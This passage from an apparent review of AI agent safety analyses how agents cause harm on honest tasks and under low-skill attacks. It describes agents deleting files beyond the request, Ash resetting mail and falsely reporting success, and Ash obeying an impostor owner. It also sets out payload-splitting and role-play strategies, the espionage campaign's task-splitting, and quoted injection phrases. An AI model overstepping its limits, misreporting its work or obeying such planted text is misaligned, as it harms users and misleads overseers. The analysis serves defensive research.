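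In **goal overreach**, an agent does things nobody asked it to do. Qu and colleagues gave coding agents a casually worded request to tidy a folder of five files. Two files were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth was an old-looking backup with the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four products they tested deleted the backup, and Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything in the folder. All of them would have passed a test that only checked whether the rubbish was gone.

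Agents can also overreach by reading too much. In an example from *SNARE* (2026), a user asked for an old database to be moved to a new format. All four agents exposed the production credentials, although they could have done the job by referring to the credentials by name.

A **forgotten constraint** is different from a broken one. The Replit agent broke a freeze it had been told about repeatedly, while the OpenClaw assistant had lost its instruction by the time it deleted the mail. A model works only from the text it is given. On long jobs, agent programs often replace older text with a summary, and a rule that the summary omits no longer has any effect, however forcefully it was repeated at the start.

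Context can also disappear when one model hands work to another. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which one model splits a job into small steps and another carries them out. They selected 43 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused at the first step when working alone but that the combined system had not refused. They then reran the tasks, and Sonnet did harm in 28% of them when given the original requests and in 79% when given the same jobs as a list of steps. The size of this gap is not typical, because the researchers chose tasks on which the two set-ups had already differed. Still, both conditions used the same model and differed only in the form of the request.

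Several of these mechanisms arise because people leave most limits unsaid. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder, for example, rarely adds that it should keep the saved passwords. Jones and colleagues grouped hundreds of requests that had led to harm and found that vague requests to clean up often led agents to delete too much. More generally, the agents did not reliably follow sensible defaults such as preserving data, limiting the scope of changes and granting as few permissions as possible.

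### How often honest tasks end in harm

Measuring how often agents fail in everyday use requires tasks that people would give them anyway. In most experiments with honest requests, researchers instead rewrite a request until an agent fails, or build a scenario around a trap. These methods are good for finding rare failures, but the resulting percentages are weak evidence of how often those failures occur in normal work. The published rates also measure different things.

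| Study | Origin of the tasks | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, before rewriting | Ordinary desktop tasks | Harm in at least one of five runs | Apparently 8 of 66 tasks (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 10 of 66 (Operator) |
| Jones and colleagues, after rewriting | The same tasks, reworded up to ten times | Harm at any point in the search | 65% of searches (Haiku 4.5), 74% (Operator), 86% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
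| Chen and colleagues | Reworded shell tasks on which other agents had already done harm | Task completed and harm done in a single run | 51% to 72%, depending on the model |
| Qu and colleagues | Scenarios built around traps | At least one trap triggered in a run | 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on product and model |
| *SNARE* | Scenarios adapted to provoke overreach | An unauthorised action | 19.5% overall |
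| Ding and colleagues | Hand-written tasks, many with hidden attackers | Harm in at least one of three runs | 48% (Opus 4.5), 73% (Sonnet 4.5) |

Only the first row comes from unmodified tasks, and it is a by-product of a filtering step. Jones and colleagues wanted to show that their rewording caused the harm, so they ran each of 66 tasks from OSWorld, a standard set of desktop jobs, five times in its original form and kept only those in which the agent did no harm. This left 58 tasks for Haiku 4.5 and 56 for OpenAI's Operator. If the filter accounts for all the missing tasks, Haiku 4.5 did harm at least once on 8 of the 66 tasks, and Operator on 10.

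This implies that between 2% and 12% of Haiku's ordinary runs were harmful, depending on whether each failing task failed once or all five times. For Operator the range is 3% to 15%. These are rough figures for models from 2025. The researchers hand-picked tasks for which they could think of a plausible harm, so a typical working day might well contain fewer hazards. Human reviewers also rejected about a fifth of the harms they checked from the automatic judge's reports.

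The second row shows how much the results change when a model searches for wordings that lead to harm. The model suggested small changes to each request, such as leaving out a safety condition or giving the agent more discretion, and the agent tried the new version. If no harm resulted, the model reworded the request again. Other models checked that the request still sounded like something an honest user might write.

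Ten attempts would sometimes produce harm even without rewording. If all 66 tasks were equally risky, Haiku's 8 failing tasks would imply about a 2.6% chance of harm per run, and ten unmodified runs would produce at least one harm about 23% of the time. The searches succeeded 65% of the time, so the rewording very probably accounts for most of their successes. This supports the claim that small omissions in a request can be dangerous, but how often real users make those omissions is still unknown.

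Chen and colleagues used a similar search on 200 shell-scripting tasks but replaced the judge with two automatic tests, one for the requested result and one for a particular harm. In one example, the user asks for a script that adds the contents of one file to another without adding them again if it runs twice. The agent meets this condition by emptying the source file. Rewording a task once led the agent to produce the requested result and cause the harm in 16% or 21% of attempts, depending on which model did the rewording. With up to five rewordings, the figures were 64% and 71%.

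The search found 1,046 such tasks, and the researchers kept the 150 that model judges rated best. They then tested four newer models that were not used in the search. On average, these models completed 95% of the tasks, but in 58% of all tasks they also caused the harm. Even the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed only 45% of the tasks without causing the harm. Whenever a model completed a task and caused the harm, a user who checked only the requested result would have been satisfied.

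Human reviewers accepted 21 of 25 sampled tasks as fair tests, so perhaps one in six of the 150 is flawed, which is too few to explain the result. The selection of tasks is a more serious limit, because every one had already led some agent into harm. The 58% figure shows that newer models often cause harm on the same tasks as older ones, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary scripting jobs lead to harm.

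Qu and colleagues wrote their 500 scenarios in advance instead of searching for ones that made a particular agent fail. Each scenario has a safe way to finish the job and at least one trap, such as the password backup in the messy folder. The researchers kept a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent set off fewer traps than a scripted reckless one. They then did about 7,500 runs with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands.

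The software around the model had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 triggered a trap in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed more of the tasks, about 75% compared with 70% for Claude Code, so its lower rate did not come from doing less work. Claims about how safe a model is therefore mean little unless they name the product it runs in.

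Their study also showed that a benchmark will miss some failures if its requests always state what the user has authorised. For 76 scenarios, they compared requests with and without a paragraph stating this. Removing the paragraph raised Claude Code's rate from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. In the main set, where other features of the scenarios also varied, the effect with GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points, so stating what is authorised probably helps less than the first comparison suggests.

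These rates should be read as slightly too high. In a sample of 50 runs, human reviewers disagreed with about a quarter of the failures that the automatic rules had flagged, and all of the disputed failures came from one type of scenario. At least one of the 24 scenario types also tests whether agents obey prompt injections, so the set includes some attacks even though it is otherwise about honest work.

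A low rate can also reflect a lack of ability rather than safety. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested nine models on 90 desktop tasks in which the agent should have noticed missing context, an ambiguity or an impossible goal. The agents carried on at consistently high rates. Smaller models appeared safer only because they often could not reach the harmful step. Reminders to think about the context gave limited protection.

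### Hidden attackers behind harmless requests

Every user instruction in the study by Ding and colleagues is benign, but at least 114 of its 300 tasks, and perhaps 159, involve an attacker. Because the instructions are benign, the study's striking 73.0% failure rate for Sonnet 4.5 is the result most easily mistaken for a measure of accidents. The agent meets a phishing attempt in 64 tasks and a deceptive pop-up in 50. Another 45 concern malware and code injection, and the examples given involve hostile scripts in an email or a software project.

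Leaving out all 159 tasks barely changes the rate of harm. The results by category imply that Sonnet 4.5 did harm in 98 of the other 141 tasks, or 70%. Claude Opus 4.5 did harm in 67 of them, or 48%, the same as its overall rate.

Even those 141 tasks do not all involve accidental harm. Some concern forgery, harassment or gambling sites, where the person giving the instruction might want what the agent delivers. The 25 tasks on leaking data come closer to accidental harm. In one, the agent forwards a document to an outside recipient without considering that it contains confidential credentials. Sonnet failed 23 of the 25 and Opus failed 11.

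The scoring also raises the figures, because a task counts as failed if any of its three runs is harmful. Opus failed 144 tasks at least once and 89 of them all three times, so someone who runs a task once faces a failure rate between 36% and 42%.

The records of what the agents did are more useful for understanding accidents than the headline rate. In the code injection tasks, both Claude models read a project's introductory notes, trusted them and ran its setup scripts without reading the scripts first. An agent with that habit would also miss a script that empties a live database by mistake. In other tasks the danger was visible. Opus, for example, described a website as a gambling site and still wrote a trading guide for it.

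When the Claude models refused, they also nearly always did so at the first step. They rarely reconsider as late as the tenth screen, where a hazard such as a shared database might first appear.

### What the standard tests leave out

Tests of agent safety have focused on attackers. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark that pairs each of 17 tools a user might call with each of 62 attacks. In all 1,054 cases, an attacker's instruction arrives in the text that a tool returns, so the benchmark cannot reproduce any of the 92 failures in the registry that happened without an adversary. Kumar and colleagues suggest covering these failures with tests that vary the workload, the permissions and the state of the system and contain no hostile text.

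InjecAgent was designed to study indirect prompt injection, so its cases reasonably all include an injection. The audit shows that a good score on this benchmark is no evidence that an agent avoids accidents, but the audit cannot show that the whole field has the same gap.

Surveys give a broader but less direct view. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) identified 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour, 17 of them peer-reviewed, and grouped them under headings such as tool use, memory and multi-agent systems. These headings don't separate attacks from accidents, so the total doesn't show how many of the benchmarks could detect a Replit-style deletion. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the category for unrequested actions on benign tasks contains only the paper by Qu and colleagues.

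Few benchmarks measure overreach on benign tasks, but the gap has been closing quickly. Qu and colleagues wrote that no earlier benchmark measured this, which is true only under a narrow definition of overreach. ToolEmu tested 144 risky situations with harmless instructions in 2023, and *Just Do It!?* came out the year before Qu and colleagues' study. Chen and colleagues list three more benchmarks from 2026 that test coding agents for side effects or overstepped limits.

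Tests on normal work are still rare. *Risky-Bench* (2026) points out that most safety benchmarks use standalone scenarios, which makes it hard to observe risks that build up during a long, realistic job. A short scenario would miss a failure like the OpenClaw deletion, because an agent is unlikely to lose an instruction within a few steps.

### Reliability fault or security failure?

A security specialist might object that harms without an attacker don't belong in a comparison with attacks. *Risky-Bench* uses "AI security" to mean resilience against deliberate adversaries, and by that definition the Replit deletion was a reliability fault. A company could reasonably assign such faults to the people responsible for software quality.

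There is a good argument for treating accidents and attacks differently, because an accident happens only when ordinary work triggers a flaw. Suppose an agent mishandles an unusual file name that occurs in one task out of 10,000. Honest users may hardly ever notice, but an attacker who discovers the flaw can supply that file name every time. Making a failure rare may therefore be enough protection against accidents while doing almost nothing to stop someone who is looking for it.

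This is a reason to test for accidents and attacks differently, but it doesn't make the losses from accidents any smaller. Jones and colleagues sort harms by whether they affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data, as security specialists have long done. A deleted database is unavailable whoever caused the deletion. The causes of accidents and attacks also overlap. An agent following instructions from a hostile web page can use the same saved sign-in that an agent misuses during honest research.

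Models have improved somewhat, but not enough to support another version of the objection, which is that reliability faults will disappear as models get better. On the tasks of Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 did harm while completing the job 72% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 56% of the time. Jones and colleagues counted only harms that the agent had worked towards after misreading what the user wanted, and excluded simple slips that greater skill should cure, such as clicking the wrong button. The harms they counted were still common in the strongest models they tried. More skill also lets an agent get further with a bad plan. *Just Do It!?* illustrates this, because its small models failed early.

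An agent's own skill can make an accident much worse, with no skill needed from any person. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, an outside organisation. As far as anyone knows, no person wanted that company attacked, so judged by intent the failure had no attacker. Hugging Face's defenders still faced much the same problem as they would with a skilled human attacker.

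## How far does an attacker get by simply asking?

An agent that forwards a confidential document by mistake may also send it to a stranger who asks. Mostly by chatting and sending emails, Shapira and colleagues got agents to hand over private messages, delete their own memory files and accept a new administrator. Their cases show that these failures happen, but they did not estimate how often. A benchmark of customer-service chat gives rates, but it measures what a model agrees to, not what an agent does. In a real espionage campaign in 2025, skilled operators also used requests that looked like routine work.

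### Six agents and twenty researchers

The laboratory agents ran in early 2026 on OpenClaw, the program behind the deleted emails described earlier. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account and its own virtual machine with unrestricted shell access. Each was also on Discord, a group-chat service where its owner and other people could message it, and could rewrite the files that held its instructions.

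Such wide permissions are normal for OpenClaw. A typical installation lets the agent run shell commands, use the file system and send data over the network by default (*Beware of Agentic Botnets*, 2026). *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) calls the program highly representative of current agents, because companies often imitate or adapt popular open-source projects. That judgement is about how the software is built, so we can't infer from it whether a company's own agent would give a stranger the same answers.

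The laboratory exposed less data than normal use would, because the virtual machines held only what the researchers put there. On a personal computer, an OpenClaw agent can by default reach every local file and credential. But the laboratory was more hostile, since few working agents spend two weeks in a chat room with people trying to break them. The software was also immature. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and people prompted most of what the agents did.

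### What strangers obtained

The largest disclosure began with a conversation about lost emails. A researcher with no authority over Ash, one of the Kimi agents, rejected every solution it offered and then accused it of breaching privacy. The agent apologised. The researcher said time was running out and asked for a table of all messages since the previous day, explaining that it would be faster to filter a list. Ash returned the sender, subject and internal identifier of 124 messages, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When the researcher asked for the text as well, the agent supplied the contents of nine unrelated emails.

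The agent ran the mailbox for itself, so this was not quite the same as exposing an owner's personal inbox. But other people had written to the agent, and they had no reason to expect that a third person would read their messages.

In a second test, the researchers had an agent called Jarvis manage a fictional owner's email, where they had planted invented personal details. The agent refused to give a non-owner the social security number contained in one email, but when the non-owner asked for the whole email, the agent handed it over with the number, a bank account and medical details visible.

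The non-owner presented the request as urgent help with a project and mentioned the owner by name. They first asked for a list of emails from a 12-hour period, then for the text and a summary of each. Jarvis listed only six emails at first. When asked to check for omissions, it produced 18, including one that contained another person's secret. While the researchers were preparing the test, Jarvis had declined to send a social security number by email, so they had to send it themselves. Jarvis treated the number as sensitive when a request drew attention to it, but not when it was one line in a longer message.

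In the third case, a researcher emailed Ash a made-up password as a secret. After the agent revealed that a secret existed, the researcher asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting single messages. When the researcher kept pressing, Ash mentioned that it could reset the whole email setup, and did so after the researcher confirmed. Ash's owner didn't know about the reset and had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

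The reset didn't even remove the secret. Ash reported that it had, but the owner could still see the email in the online mailbox. Elsewhere, Shapira and colleagues say the agent deleted the owner's entire mail server, which could wrongly suggest that the mail itself was lost.

Ash asked for confirmation before doing something drastic, as a careful agent should, but it asked the person making the request. A confirmation step protects owners only if they are the ones asked to confirm. Someone who had sent a password to the wrong address might make the same request in good faith, and the damage would then be a failure with no attacker involved.

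In the fourth case, Ash had refused a non-owner's requests for information about other users, so the non-owner changed their Discord display name to the owner's. This failed in the same channel because Ash detected that the account's permanent user ID had not changed. The non-owner then opened a new private channel under the owner's name. Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, and it accepted the name as proof of identity. It followed instructions to delete the files that stored its memory, tool settings and character, and to give someone else administrative access.

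Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one of them found this method. An attacker can try again with almost no effort if a refusal in one conversation has no effect on the next. A researcher later used the same method to send Ash a false accusation against a named person, presented as an emergency, and the agent emailed it to its whole contact list.

Some requests wasted resources without disclosing anything. A non-owner asked two agents to keep replying to each other, and they did so for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens, but one of them also set up a background task with no end date. About ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each overloaded a mail server.

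Appealing to guilt also worked, but only partly. Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of the researchers rejected each remedy Ash offered until it agreed to leave the chat server. However, Ash refused to delete its whole memory file, and a single message from its owner was enough to keep it on the server.

### What the agents refused

Shapira and colleagues also describe five attacks that failed, wholly or in part. In the first, a researcher tried to get an agent to spread hostile instructions to other agents. The researcher encoded the instructions, put them in a picture, and disguised other requests as system settings and administrator tags. The agent decoded the hidden text, identified it as an attempt to steal data, and refused to pass it on. More than 14 variations on the fake tags also failed.

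In the second case, a researcher asked an agent to send an email with a forged sender address. The researcher flattered the agent and presented the task as a technical challenge. The agent refused, calling sender forgery unethical and often illegal, and refused again when the researcher described the task as a harmless exercise.

In the third attempt, after Jarvis had disclosed the social security number, the same non-owner said that a bank account number in one of the emails was wrong and asked Jarvis to correct the stored message. The non-owner explained at some length that Jarvis could technically reach the mail server's files, but Jarvis would work only through the normal mail interface. It therefore protected the data from being altered, even though it had failed to keep the same data private.

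In the fourth, a researcher emailed the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, falsely claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents refused to cooperate. They then checked the story by asking the owner's Discord account, one of the accounts the impostor supposedly controlled. A real impostor would have given the same reassuring answer. The agents also rejected every other form of proof, so an owner who really had lost the account would have had no way to regain their trust.

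In the fifth attempt, a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When the agents later exchanged summaries of their work, Doug warned that the request looked like an attempt to probe their file systems, and Mira agreed to be stricter in future. This is encouraging, although the warning came after Mira had moved the file. Agents can also pass on bad advice. In another case, Ash adopted a set of rules that an outsider could edit on the web, then shared the link with a second agent without being asked.

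The eleven successful cases and five failed ones can't be used to calculate a success rate, because Shapira and colleagues didn't record every unsuccessful attempt and chose the cases to illustrate different problems. One of the eleven wasn't an attack; a model provider's service cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects. A single trial also reveals little. Doug and Mira gave opposite answers to the file request, even though they had the same owner and ran on the same model.

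The four best-known cases, from the 124 email records to the impersonated owner, all involved agents running on Kimi K2.5. But Doug and Mira, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, executed shell commands and listed files for people who were not their owner, and Doug gave away the owner's private email address while refusing to arrange a meeting with him. Researchers tried different things on different agents, so the study doesn't allow a fair comparison between the models.

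### Why an ordinary request works

The agents could not reliably verify who was entitled to make a request. OpenClaw's standing instructions name the owner, but the model can't check that a message comes from that person. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) adds that these agents assess messages partly by their descriptive labels, so a forged label can mislead an agent about a message's origin or authority. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. Identity checks are the obvious remedy for this weakness.

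Attackers often don't need to impersonate anyone, because each step of a harmful request can look like ordinary work. Mail assistants routinely list recent emails and summarise them. The harm comes from sending the result to someone who shouldn't have it. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues described earlier, a Claude model did more harm on selected tasks when it got them as a list of small steps, which gives some independent support for this explanation.

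Refusals in the laboratory mostly followed visible signs of harm. A model's training data will have included descriptions of abuse that involve social security numbers, forged senders and blocks of encoded text. A request to forward an email contains no such sign. This would explain why the attempts that looked most like hacking failed while some ordinary requests succeeded.

Shapira and colleagues suggest from this pattern that low-effort social attacks may be a more immediate threat to deployed agents than the technical jailbreaks (inputs designed to defeat a model's safety training) that dominate research. Their cases show that social attacks can be enough, but not that technical attacks matter less, because nobody in the study tried an optimised one. The 'technical' attacks they did try, such as encoded text and fake administrator tags, take little skill.

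Pressure is the least certain of the explanations. The researchers hypothesize that agents give in to urgency and guilt because models are trained to be helpful and to respond to distress. Urgency can also backfire. Mira listed it among the features that made the story about the stolen accounts look like social engineering. To measure the effect, someone would have to send the same requests many times with and without pressure.

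### What customers can talk a model into

Most businesses are more likely to encounter a customer who wants an undeserved refund than a researcher pretending to be the owner. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) tested five models on 100 hostile customer messages across ten kinds of service. Most were requests for money or favours, such as a waived fee, and some were requests for other people's private data. In each test, a model received a short job description and one message, and wrote one reply. Two models then scored the reply from 0 to 5 for how far it complied with the request, and scores of 4 and 5 counted as successful attacks.

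The results varied most by type of service. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time against the airline assistant and 28% against the hotel desk. The success rate was between 13% and 17% for the bank, the car dealer and a shopping helpline, and about 6% or below for housing, healthcare and a second-hand marketplace.

After adjusting for the type of service and the judge, Zhang puts the success rate at 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% for GPT-5, 14.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-4o and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. The margins of error for the first two overlap, so their order is uncertain. GPT-5 did clearly worse than the older GPT-4o, so newer models don't necessarily resist customers better. All five models are old, and the figures are weak evidence about their successors.

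The wording of the message mattered as well.

| Strategy | What the customer does | Adjusted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Payload splitting | Breaks the request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to combine | 26.2% |
| Adversarial suffix | Adds pressure, a link or a meaningless string of characters | 19.3% |
| Role play | Claims authority or gives the model a new role | 12.3% |
| Obfuscation | Hides the request in a code or in odd spelling | 12.3% |
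| Instruction manipulation | Tells the model to forget its rules | 10.2% |

None of these strategies takes much skill. Even the adversarial suffixes appear to be handwritten, whereas in other research an optimiser usually computes them. Splitting a request worked best, which fits the idea that models judge the pieces of a request more leniently than the whole. It may also have worked best because a model that merely joins the pieces and prints them has already carried out part of the attack. Zhang warns that a single reply may capture only this first step, not a completed attack.

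The success rates in this benchmark measure the models' willingness to agree to requests, not actual losses. The models had no tools, so no customer got a refund and no data left a real system. A reply could score 4 if the model agreed to a request but admitted that it lacked the access to carry it out. In a real deployment, the payment software might still reject a refund that the model had agreed to.

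The airline's high figure may also reflect the test as much as it reflects airlines. The airline assistant's job description requires it to follow company policy and keep goodwill gestures "within caps", but doesn't state the policy or the caps. A model that agreed to waive a charge may have had no information showing that it shouldn't. The online shop's assistant, by contrast, was explicitly told not to create discounts or carry out encoded instructions. Each type of service was also tested with about ten messages, so one message can change the rate by up to ten percentage points.

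The judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were also among the models tested. They ranked the strategies in nearly the same order, but two models can share a bias, and Zhang recommends a check against human ratings without reporting one. The figure for obfuscation is the least reliable because one judge often failed to return a usable score for encoded messages, and the paper contradicts itself on whether the missing scores were filled in by hand or left out.

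Real customers could do better or worse than these figures suggest. They can keep arguing after the first refusal, as the researcher who obtained the 124 email records did, but they also need the agent to act on its promise.

### A spying campaign made of routine tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the Claude Code espionage campaign mentioned earlier as an example of a malicious owner. Anthropic calls the Chinese state-linked group behind it GTG-1002.

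Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains how the operators got a model trained to avoid harm to take part. They presented the work as defensive testing by a legitimate security firm. Their software also split each intrusion into separate technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a credential, that looked legitimate on their own. Professional security testers send similar requests, but their work is lawful because the organisation under test has consented. The model had no way to check whether the targets had done so.

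The group aimed at about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. A shorter Anthropic post under the same title puts human involvement at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The operators had to check the model's results because it sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented public information as secret.

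Anthropic describes the operation behind these ordinary-looking requests as well resourced and professionally coordinated. The operators relied mainly on open-source security tools and wrote the software that connected those tools to the model and kept track of each intrusion. Judged by what the attackers had to supply, this was a sophisticated attack, because although ordinary language was enough to deceive the model, the rest took expertise. Anthropic expects that less experienced groups could now attempt something similar. That may be right, but a campaign run by experts is weak evidence for it.

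The attackers used an agent they controlled to attack third parties. They didn't trick someone else's agent into harming its owner. For a company that deploys its own agents, GTG-1002 is mainly a warning about attacks on its network.

The account also comes from the company that made the model. It omits the victims' names and the number of tasks Claude refused, so readers can't work out how often the deception succeeded. According to the account, the group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Anthropic could look at the requests together, while the model received each task without the malicious context.

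### Would basic security have been enough?

People have argued over how seriously to take simple attacks since at least February 2025, when Li and colleagues published their experiments with planted Reddit posts. Besides the theft of card details described earlier, they got Anthropic's Computer Use agent to download and run a file from a deliberately suspicious website in 10 of 10 trials, and to send a fraudulent request for money or card details from its user's email account in another 10 of 10. The trials began once the agent had reached a planted post, and in the email test it already had the user's login details. The agent was an early product, so these results are best treated as historical.

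*Basic Security Defeats ‘Sophisticated’ LLM Agent Attacks*, a security blogger's reply on flyingpenguin, argues that the card theft worked only because the researchers assumed nobody had taken basic precautions. Checking the product against known manufacturers would have exposed the invented refrigerator used as bait. A list of approved websites would have kept the agent off the hostile page, and a rule that payments go only through verified processors would have protected the card. If those failed, ordinary fraud monitoring should have caught a purchase from an unknown seller.

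The post unfairly accuses the paper of failing even to acknowledge fundamental protections. Li and colleagues recommend lists of trusted domains, and they want agents to ask the user before visiting a new site or downloading a file. The two sides largely agree on what precautions a careful developer should take, but they disagree about whether developers take them.

The later evidence goes against the critic on that question. In 2026, a typical OpenClaw installation still gave the agent shell, file and outbound network access by default. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* also describes ZeroClaw, a stricter rewrite that limits outbound network commands to an approved list. So the precaution is practical, but OpenClaw users have to add it themselves.

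flyingpenguin gives reasons to think the precautions would work, but no tests. The reasoning is convincing for the card theft, since an agent that can't open an unknown website can't fill in a form there. It is much less convincing for attacks that stay within approved channels. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, a research agent picked out a planted document from a database of more than 10,000 in all 100 trials. A list of approved sources would have let that document through if the list included the database.

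The same is true of the 124 email records. The agent gave them to a person in a conversation it was supposed to be having, with no strange website or payment involved. None of the critic's four checks verifies who is making the request. Li and colleagues came closer to addressing this problem by recommending separate authentication for sensitive operations.

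## What attacks on agents are seen in the wild, and how skilled are they?

Li and colleagues planted their hostile Reddit posts themselves, but in 2026 several research teams looked for real cases. On the public web they mostly found crude text, much of it apparently written by site owners who wanted to confuse AI crawlers or keep them away. The more serious attacks reached agents through software packages, agent skills and instruction files. These attacks took more expertise, but most of it went into ordinary malware and getting people or agents to install it.

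### Instructions planted on web pages

In April 2026 Google published a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers first looked for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". Google's Gemini model then classified each passage by its purpose and by whether it fitted the page around it, and people checked the results. These later steps were needed because most of the phrase matches came from articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

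Some of the remaining passages were pranks, such as telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Others were requests for extra context in any AI summary, which Google considers benign. Businesses tried to make assistants recommend them over competitors. Other site owners tried to keep agents out, and one directed them to a page that never finishes loading. Google classed two groups as malicious: a small number of attempts to steal data, and commands to delete the files on a user's machine.

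Most authors seemed to be individuals running experiments or pranks. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, which Google takes as a sign of growing interest. Google gives no counts, and a rise from 25 pages to 33 would also be 32%. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the archive, although one snapshot can be 50% larger than another.

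For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for nearly 4,000 phrases. They reviewed the matches and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected servers gave a total of 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts (a host is roughly a website). An injection can have more than one purpose, so the rows below add up to more than these totals.

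| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce rubbish | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the totals imply that at least 1,617 hosts had both kinds of injection. Much of the disruption therefore probably comes from site owners who want to spoil the output of anyone scraping their pages. Only 157 injections were meant to make an agent run a harmful command. Of the 13 aimed at data, nine were meant only to extract the system prompt. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as "slowly but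 surely filling up" with traps for AI agents, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of eight pages in a million.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a post for the security company Forcepoint published the same week as Google's, describes more alarming cases. One page had a hidden comment with instructions for agents to send \$5,000 through a PayPal link. Another directed them to a donation page, and a third contained a command to delete what looks like a backup folder. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using the technique as a weapon, but the post documents only the planted text and doesn't identify any agent that obeyed it or any victim.

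Several of the ten also look like jokes or puzzles. One tells the AI to write a poem about corn, and another tells it to keep repeating the word "cows". The one Sewani considers most sophisticated is labeled "AI funnies". An apparent attempt to steal a secret key also tells the agent not to reveal "the flag", the term for the prize in a hacking contest.

Sewani infers from wording shared between sites that organised groups are supplying templates, whereas Google mostly saw individuals. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of all injections. But one of the ten most widespread templates, an instruction to send the AI's user to a particular address, appears only on one host, across 359 pages. People can also copy a famous phrase without belonging to any group, so reuse is weak evidence of organisation.

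Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different injections of this kind by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate reached 8% for small models reading plain text, while closed commercial models followed the injection in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%). In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

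These models had no tools and nothing to steal, so the experiment measured how easily planted text distracts a model from writing a summary, not how often a working agent would hand over a password. Some of the low figures also come from errors rather than resistance. When the researchers supplied a page's full code, about a fifth of the runs produced an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model.

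All three searches began with known phrases, and Sewani's used only four. Attackers who know that defenders look for "ignore previous instructions" can write something else. They can also show the hostile text only to AI agents and give ordinary crawlers a clean page. Common Crawl also leaves out private email and most social media. Khodayari and colleagues cite *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, as describing disguised and dynamic injections that a phrase search could miss. The searches therefore give a minimum number of crude injections on the public web, but can't be used to estimate what share of all injections are crude.

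### What a rise in detections means

The security company Check Point advertised a much steeper increase than Google's. According to a headline on its promotional page *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, indirect prompt injections "rose fivefold" in three months.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that detections of long malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of everything the company observed in May. The detection rate for short payloads stayed about the same. The company reasons that long payloads are more typical of attacks through documents and web pages, so the pattern is consistent with growing indirect injection. This inference is fair, but the company did not count indirect injections themselves.

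A detection means only that a detector classified some text as malicious. The text might be a real attack, a security team's own test, an article that quotes an attack, or a harmless document. If it was a real attack, the security product may have blocked it, the model may not have followed it, or the agent may have lacked the permissions to do any damage. Estimating the number of successful attacks from the number of detections would require knowing how often each of these happened.

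Changes in ordinary use can also raise the number of detections. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector wrongly flags one harmless page of text in every 1,000. The chance of at least one false alarm in a prompt of $n$ pages is

$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

This is about 0.2% for a two-page prompt and 1% for a ten-page prompt, a fivefold rise with no attackers. Check Point Research itself notes that prompts have grown to include large blocks of outside content as more companies use agents. Real attacks may well have increased too, since agents that read more outside text encounter more of what people have planted there. The company could separate the two effects by rerunning its detector on a fixed set of harmless long documents and having people check a random sample of the flagged prompts.

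### Malicious skills and packages

An attacker who gets a malicious component installed may not need to manipulate the model. Two campaigns show how this works, though nobody knows much about their victims.

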